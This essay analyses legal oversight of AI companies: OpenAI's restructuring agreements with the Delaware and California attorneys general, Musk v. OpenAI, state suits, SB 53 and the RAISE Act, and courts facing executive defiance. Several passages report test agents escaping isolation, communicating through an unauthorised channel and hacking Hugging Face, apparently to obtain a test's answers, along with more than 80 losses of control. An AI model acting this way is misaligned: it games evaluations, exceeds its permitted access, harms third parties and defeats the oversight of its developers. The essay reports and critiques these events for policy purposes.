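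Lott, Boris and colleagues compared the laws of 56 jurisdictions and surveyed the responsible offices for *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), the first systematic study of how American states oversee charities. Nearly a third of states and territories had the equivalent of less than one full-time employee overseeing charities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don’t Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says* (2016). Offices most often acted against fundraising abuses, followed by problems with trusts and with governance. In a follow-up brief, the Urban Institute found that a state's staffing was related to the scope of its outreach and enforcement.

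These figures are ten years old, but the work has probably not become easier. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing number of nonprofits and current and anticipated challenges to the officials' authority. An office that mostly pursues dishonest fundraisers also has little practice valuing an AI company or judging whether a model is safe to release.

States can hire help for a big case. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, retained outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse OpenAI's plans, and her review took just over a year. That is a reasonable pace for a corporate restructuring, but it would be far too slow if a company were about to gain decisive AI capability.

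### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI set up its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015 and has its headquarters in California, so it deals with regulators in both states. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would stop overseeing the business and run projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to reconsider. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

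Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by advocates who had campaigned against the original plan, describes the outcome as substantially better than that plan but still a loss for the public. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, while earlier press reports had suggested about $30 billion. In exchange, it lost its right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. It also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once described as reserved for the nonprofit.

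The terms are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's office, and in a similar Delaware document. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it remove the company's directors and gives it the sole power to appoint them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets, among other things.

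On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least one more of its directors served only on its own board.

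The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year.

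The California agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI expressly accepted. This is a gain for the state because, in a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) had mentioned unresolved arguments about the scope of his authority and whether California or Delaware law applied.

### What a court could enforce

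A judge could easily decide whether OpenAI had met some of these terms, while others depend heavily on how its directors choose to behave.

| Commitment | What a court could easily check | What depends on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Whether anyone else has appointed one | Whether the nonprofit keeps the shares that give it this power |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Whether the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation | Whether they follow it when profits are at stake |
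| The safety committee can halt a release | Whether it still has the authority | Whether it uses the authority |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Whether one did by the deadline | Whether that director challenges the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Whether most of them are outside management | Whether the board judges its members' other interests strictly |
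| The company publishes a progress report every year | Whether a report has appeared | Whether it reveals anything important |
| The nonprofit gives notice of major changes | Whether notice arrived 21 days ahead | Whether the nonprofit listens to objections |

The right to notice doesn't give Bonta a veto. To stop the nonprofit from giving up its special shares, he would have to persuade a court that its directors were breaching their duties, and he might have only three weeks to prepare. The agreement expressly leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board. Several of the agreement's protections, including the company's duty to get the nonprofit's approval for major changes, last only while the nonprofit holds the shares.

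The agreement sets no fine for a breach, and OpenAI has not deposited anything it would forfeit. A court could order the nonprofit to comply and punish it for disobeying. But the only parties to the agreement are the nonprofit and the attorney general, so to reach the company that builds the models, a court might have to act through the nonprofit's control over it.

Bonta also conditioned his decision not to object on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI left out something important, he could argue that the condition had failed. The condition is useful against deception, but it does little against a company that told the truth in 2025 and changed its mind later.

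Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene under charity law if the nonprofit's directors left harmful people in charge of the company, or if the safety committee let through a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This remedy is powerful in principle but would be hard to use, because the state would have to prove disloyalty or serious carelessness, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess directors who considered the evidence and made a bad decision. It would help if the committee had to record its reasons when it makes a decision, as Not For Private Gain recommends, but the agreement doesn't require this.

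The agreement also gives a little legal support to OpenAI's 2018 pledge to step aside for a safety-conscious rival. The company must publish the Charter, which contains the pledge, as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. OpenAI therefore can't remove the Charter from its website without risking a dispute, even though Altman's newer statement of principles omits the pledge. But publishing the pledge doesn't ensure that OpenAI will keep it, and Not For Private Gain notes that the pledge would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

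### The two boards

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the company's directors was largely a power to dismiss its own members. These directors must attend annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. This defence is strong for now, but it weakens as the company issues new shares that reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

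The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want fast growth, because it holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models. An escrow agent who earned a bonus whenever the promisor grew richer would raise the same concern.

### The first year

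In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony in Musk's case in May 2026 provided some evidence that it had. He said that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the company gave up anything valuable.

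A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026) listed the warning signs, drawing partly on OpenAI's own account. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

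It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack. The agreement entitles its chair to whatever the company's board receives, but that doesn't help if managers don't tell the board either. The attorneys general also can't learn about a problem from OpenAI until the company notices it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

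Not For Private Gain also reviewed each of the 20 commitments in the agreements in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It considered three potentially breached: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for an independent majority. It rated one as partly met and one as uncertain, and the last two were not yet due. These judgments come from critics, but they are careful, and they mainly show how little outsiders could confirm either way.

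The most specific concern is about resources. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff worked on overseeing the company, although the nonprofit's stake was by then worth close to $200 billion. The nonprofit's most important remaining power is to overrule the company on safety, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

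On September 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has advised the US government, would join the nonprofit's board but not the company's. This met the deadline for a second such director about seven weeks early, and Christiano has the kind of expertise critics had asked for. However, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards, so the other two can raise objections but need others' votes to win. Of the safety committee's members, the agreement bars only the chair from the company's board.

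In October 2026 campaigners who had already complained to Bonta about the board published the *OpenAI Report Card*. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, which seems fair given the evidence about the boards. It also pointed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in that contract.

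The campaigners' criticisms on safety are less reliable. They wrote that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and then dismantled four safety teams, but one of the four, the Superalignment team, disbanded in 2024, well before the agreement. The agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring, so a shorter mission statement elsewhere is not necessarily a breach. The campaigners also treated adequate staffing of the safety committee as a requirement of the agreement, but the agreement only obliges the company to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement, but it may never get staff if it doesn't ask for them.

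OpenAI said before the deal that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". After the Hugging Face attack, it said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. It also paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, and in August promised new safeguards and an update to the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. These steps are sensible, but OpenAI chose them itself and took them after the harm.

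The attorneys general have since begun to use their legal powers. Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on the company. Bonta has also served one, as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. A subpoena lets the states demand records that the company hasn't volunteered, which makes it much more useful than a scheduled meeting, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any promise. News of Delaware's subpoena came more than three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

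### Why the attorneys general may hold back

Bonta and Jennings had the most influence over OpenAI before its restructuring was complete, when it still needed them not to object. Now they have to bring a case themselves, and OpenAI can afford to contest it for years. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only for the major changes that require 21 days' notice. Nothing in the agreement obliges OpenAI to pay for experts to investigate a safety failure.

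Both attorneys general are elected, and either could have a successor with other priorities. The California agreement ends whenever both sides consent in writing, so a friendlier attorney general could release OpenAI from it without asking a court.

They also have reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. California's agreement opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay in California next to its commitments on safety and charitable assets. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there and could leave. Wyoming was in a similar position when it let bankrupt coal companies keep mining.

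Undoing the restructuring would hurt many people who had no part in any breach. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, and the company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The charity would lose money too. If a legal battle cut the company's value by a fifth, the charity's $190 billion stake would lose $38 billion, more than ten times what California won for the public from Blue Cross. An attorney general whose job is to protect charitable assets would hesitate to risk such a loss, and OpenAI knows it. She could more plausibly ask a court to replace a few directors or order the nonprofit to hire safety staff, which would cost the charity far less.

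All of this assumes that OpenAI would obey a court. It might not if it had decisive AI capability, so the attorneys general's best chance to restrain it would come before then, through a safety committee that saw the danger and refused to let the company proceed.

Google and Meta, which were never charities, have not had to accept comparable terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but in Delaware only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. OpenAI's experience also gives founders of future AI companies a reason not to start them as charities, since the public would have a claim on those companies if the founders later wanted to change course.

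## Lawsuits and safety laws that hold AI companies to their statements

OpenAI's history as a charity gave two attorneys general unusual power over it. Enforcing other AI companies' safety promises requires different law, as does enforcing the many OpenAI promises that charity law doesn't cover. A public statement usually creates no legal duty by itself, so whoever sues has to fit it into a category that courts recognise. The category determines who can sue and what a court can order.

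| Law | Who can usually sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, and outsiders whom they meant to benefit | Damages or, less often, keeping the promise |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, trustees and sometimes donors | Returning assets to the charitable purpose, or replacing the people in charge |
| Consumer deception | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, in many states, people who lost money | Ending the practice and giving money back; often civil penalties if a state sues |
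| Securities | Investors who traded at a price distorted by a false statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Compensation for investors, penalties, or a ban on running a public company |
| AI safety statutes | The state's attorney general | Civil penalties |

Contract law enforces bargains, and a company that posts a safety pledge on its website usually gets nothing from the public in return. A large customer could write the pledge into its purchase contract, but that customer could later agree to drop it, and the public would have no say.

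Deception law compares what a company says with the facts. A company that says it tests its models in isolation, knowing that it doesn't, is deceiving people. But a promise to pause probably isn't deceptive if the company meant it at the time and changed its mind three years later. Deception law therefore does little about the type shift problem, although it gives a company a reason to announce a change of policy instead of leaving the old promise on its website.

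Securities law has a different gap, because investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that a false statement caused them a loss. The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026) describes a dispute over this requirement. A jury found that Elon Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to walk away from buying the company. In November 2026 he asked an appeals court to reverse the verdict, arguing that the shareholders had not shown that his announcement caused the fall in the share price.

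If an AI company secretly drops a safeguard and gains a commanding lead, its shares rise, and its investors have no loss to recover unless the breach comes out and the price falls. Even then, the compensation goes to investors, not to the people the safeguard protected. Securities law may still matter more to OpenAI soon. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A listing would give it many more shareholders who could sue over a misleading statement about safety.

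### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024, when he ran a competitor, he sued the company, Altman and Brockman. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to be open source and remain a nonprofit. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

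Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and award damages to its charitable arm, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) puts the amount at stake at $134 billion. OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have sole control.

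Musk first asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit while the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. If the gifts had created a trust, she said, the balance would tip towards Musk. There was also evidence that he had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

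Lawyers disagreed about that question. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert, much as parents can't choose a grown child's career. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the claim without a trial, arguing that no trust existed and that Musk had no standing to enforce one.

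The judge ruled against OpenAI in January 2026. The company had argued that Musk lacked standing because he gave the money through an intermediary. She wrote that accepting this argument would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She also cited a private note from 2017, reproduced in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). In it, Brockman worried that if OpenAI said it was committed to the nonprofit and became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". New India Abroad reported that the judge had said at an earlier hearing that there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders gave assurances about the nonprofit structure.

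The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when, and the judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

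The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI's promise was binding. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, what its terms were or whether OpenAI broke them. The January ruling held only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Neither future donors nor OpenAI can therefore cite the case to prove whether such promises bind a company.

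The deadline for suing can help a company that moves away from its promise in small steps. An early step may do too little harm to be worth a lawsuit, and by the time the harm is obvious, it may be too late to challenge that step. Musk had three years to sue, a period that generally starts when a claimant knows, or should know, about the breach. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the verdict implies that his three years began before August 2021, more than four years before OpenAI completed its restructuring.

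California law gives the attorney general more time, ten years, to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the verdict against Musk doesn't bind the state. But Attorney General Bonta declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 and settled his own concerns about the restructuring by agreement six months later.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's nonprofit and the company it controls. Unlike the 2025 agreement, the suit names the company directly. It relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

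The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own.

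So the two sides mostly agree that the attack happened and disagree about what OpenAI had told people and what it knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that three kinds of assurance were misleading:

- OpenAI said it monitored its models robustly. The complaint alleges that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.
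- OpenAI said it tested models in environments secure enough to prevent real-world damage. Bonta alleges that it knew the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed.
- OpenAI said it ran experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. By its own account it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. It describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases containing health information and one that gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

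According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The legal importance of the difference depends on what the undisclosed incidents were and whether OpenAI presented its public list as complete. "Loss of control" could cover both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a hospital database.

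California Attorney General Bonta says he can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. He served a subpoena on September 30, which *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the next day. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet decided whether that response was inadequate.

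OpenAI denies hiding its failures. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. It had also notified the affected organisations, according to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

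That reply doesn't rebut the deception claim, because a false statement about constant oversight would still be false even if other labs had the same problem with their agents. It is a better answer to the nuisance claim, where a judge may ask whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable by its industry's standards. Bonta, for his part, will need statements specific enough to be false, because courts often treat words like "robust" as opinion or advertising.

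Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger they pose to the public, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count each misleading communication, as the trial judge did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants. A California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in that case in 2022.

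### Other states, the FTC and the nonprofits

Eight other states had filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and allowing harm to children. Arizona's counts include deception over OpenAI's failure to secure its test environments. The states want penalties, deletion of data and orders that could halt advanced AI testing until specific safeguards are in place, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

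The states hope that filing separately will get their cases before local juries. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to end the threat by winning over one official. If each of the eight states had a 20% chance of winning and the results were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one win. The true figure is probably lower, because the suits rely on much of the same evidence, so a weakness in one may appear in all of them. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI can't count on a change of party to end the suits.

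On the same day, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine a company that violates an earlier order. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. The order from a first settlement with an AI company could therefore be worth more to the FTC than any money the settlement brought in.

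In November, Claims Journal reported that a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. They too rely on California's unfair competition rules, which let private claimants sue only if they have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet that test by showing it diverted resources to respond to the practice it is challenging. Even with standing, the nonprofits would be asking one trial judge to stop much of an industry, and a sympathetic judge may still prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

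### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes part of a company's safety policy legally binding. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

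The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The company may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

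SB 53 requires a company to follow its current policy. This makes a breach easier to prove, because a court doesn't have to find that anyone relied on the policy or lost money. But the company writes the policy and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it didn't prevent that decision because it doesn't require a company to keep an old policy.

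A company also benefits from vague wording in its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework promised for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so enforcement depends on whether California Attorney General Rob Bonta thinks the case is worth pursuing.

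When Bonta sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, the front page of his complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for penalties, while the older laws also let a judge order changes. SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and many of the 80 incidents might never have been reported to the state under this law.

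New York's RAISE Act follows the same model, with some stricter terms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

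OpenAI's revenue in 2026 is about $50 billion, or $5.7 million an hour. At that rate, it takes in the amount of California's maximum penalty in less than 11 minutes and New York's in about half an hour. A state could multiply the penalty by proving many violations, but it would have to prove 137 separate ones, at $1 million each, to cost OpenAI one day's revenue. A few weeks' lead over a competitor is surely worth far more than a $1 million fine.

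The federal government has tried to remove these laws. A proposed moratorium on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

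Companies can also challenge these laws. Musk's xAI asked a federal court to suspend another California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and the state has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins, companies might use the same reasoning against SB 53's publication requirements.

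### Whether a court can keep up

Courts are slow compared with AI development. The shareholders' case against Musk was still on appeal four and a half years after the statements at issue. Musk's own case against OpenAI took 27 months from his first filing to the dismissal. A share sale had valued OpenAI at about $80 billion when he first sued, and investors valued it at $852 billion when he lost. A penalty set to deter the company at the start of that case would have been about a tenth as large, relative to its value, by the end.

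Public nuisance cases can take even longer. Californian cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. Unlike lead paint, AI models can change during a lawsuit. According to Bonta's complaint, the models OpenAI is developing are drastically more advanced than those on the market, so an order designed around the July test environment could be out of date before a judge signs it.

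The main way around this is a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant until the trial. A judge can issue one within weeks, though Musk waited about three months before a judge refused his request. California courts grant injunctions more readily to the state than to private claimants. If the attorney general shows a reasonable probability of winning under a law that allows injunctions, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. For a company close to decisive AI capability, this early ruling would matter far more than the final judgment.

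Courts get more information than any outsider who reads what a company publishes. Musk's lawyers got Brockman's private note, which no voluntary report would have contained. Judges can order a company to hand over records, make its executives testify under oath and punish them for lying. But someone has to suspect a breach first and then win the argument over access. If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI gave him very little in the seven weeks between his September subpoena and the lawsuit, and seven weeks is a significant part of the time between one frontier model and the next.

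The size of the remedy depends on whether a judge sets a fixed penalty for the breach or forbids it. OpenAI could pay even the Johnson & Johnson penalty from about two days' revenue. But if a court orders the company not to run a certain kind of test and the company disobeys, the judge can impose fines that grow each day and, in serious cases, jail the people responsible. The court doesn't have to set a penalty in advance that matches the company's gain, so an order suits the power shift problem better than a fixed fine does.

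Judges are more likely to grant a narrow order than a broad one because they know how much damage a broad order can do. A realistic order in California's case might require OpenAI to keep cyber tests physically disconnected from the internet and to give a court-appointed monitor live access to its incident logs. The monitor could return to the judge when the technology changed, without starting a new lawsuit. A monitor who saw the same warning signs as OpenAI's staff in June could have asked for an emergency order before the attack on Hugging Face began.

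## Courts facing governments that could ignore them

If OpenAI defied an order like that, the judge could send officers to seize its money or arrest its executives. A judge who rules against the federal government has nobody comparable to send, because the US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, work for the Justice Department, which also defends the government in court. Reader Supported News' *The Supreme Court Has No Army* quotes Alexander Hamilton, who wrote that the judiciary "must ultimately depend upon the aid of the executive arm". In 1957 President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a federal order that let Black students attend a school, but no court could have sent them to enforce an order against him.

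### Why governments obey anyway

A government that defies a court may lose public support. Through a ruling, everyone learns at once that the government has exceeded its limits, and in Weingast's account citizens need this kind of signal to resist together. In *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, Grossmann interviews three political scientists who find that Americans respond well to courts that strike down executive action, and that partisanship does not seem to interfere. But voters who approve of a ruling may still re-elect the president who ignored it, if they like his other policies.

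Officials also have legal duties of their own. A judge can hold an official in civil contempt and impose fines or jail until he complies, or in criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. In Minnesota, a judge held a Justice Department lawyer in contempt because the government had not returned a released detainee's identity documents. Contempt puts pressure on someone who gains far less from the breach than the president does, so a modest penalty may be enough to make him comply. However, a president can pardon criminal contempt, as Donald Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

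A government may also obey courts so that they can restrain its opponents after a change of power. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, used this idea to explain why Japan's long-ruling party controlled judges more closely than American politicians did. Suppose a government would gain 10 by ignoring a ruling, but its opponents would then ignore the courts too if they won the next election, leaving it 40 worse off. If the government has a 50% chance of losing the election, its expected loss from ignoring the ruling is 20, so it obeys. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is 4, so it ignores the ruling.

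Finally, governments obey courts partly out of habit. Reader Supported News describes an unbroken norm of presidential compliance that goes back at least to the Civil War, but nobody can tell how strong such a norm is until a government tests it.

### What the counts show

Trump's second term has tested whether courts can constrain a government that could ignore their orders. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the administration's first 15 months. A Washington Post analysis from July 2025, quoted in AlterNet's *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts*, used a looser definition of non-compliance. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) lists cases in which judges voiced concern about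 non-compliance. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) covers only immigration habeas cases, in which detainees ask a judge to rule their detention unlawful.

| Count | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, in Thanawala | A judge ruled that the administration was violating an order, leaving aside individual immigration petitions | 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked the administration |
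| Washington Post, in AlterNet | Someone accused officials of defying an order | About a third of more than 160 lawsuits |
| Just Security | A judge voiced concern about non-compliance | 34 cases, plus at least 740 habeas cases by June 2026 |
| Pompilio and Wittes | A judge found that officials had not fully followed a specific order | 300 habeas cases |

The gap between a third and an eighth probably reflects the difference between accusations and findings more than any change in behaviour. NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) reports the Post's accusations as established defiance. The habeas counts give no rate because neither compares violations with the total number of orders. Nearly two-thirds of Pompilio and Wittes's cases came from Minnesota, the site of a large immigration operation, where a judge had already compiled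 a list.

These cases also vary widely in seriousness. In 143 of the 300, the government missed a filing deadline, sometimes by only an hour. In 110 it released a detainee late or failed to show that it had released him, and in eight it deported someone despite an order not to. Judges nearly always got the government to comply in the end, usually by threatening contempt or daily fines. But in the Associated Press's 31 lawsuits, many of them about major policies, officials backed down in only about a third. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, since a government loses much less by releasing one person than by giving up a policy.

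The White House told the Associated Press that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain, of a conservative legal group, said officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court did let the policy proceed, limit the judge's attempts to correct or punish the violation, or both. But a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court suspends it, so a later victory doesn't excuse the earlier disobedience. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent presidents, though nobody has published an equivalent count for those presidents.

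Judges have got detainees released but have done little to deter further breaches. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges rarely held anyone in contempt, and that in most cases nobody identified the people responsible. Some of the New Jersey violations do not appear in the records of the cases concerned, and became known only because a judge in another case ordered the government to list its failures.

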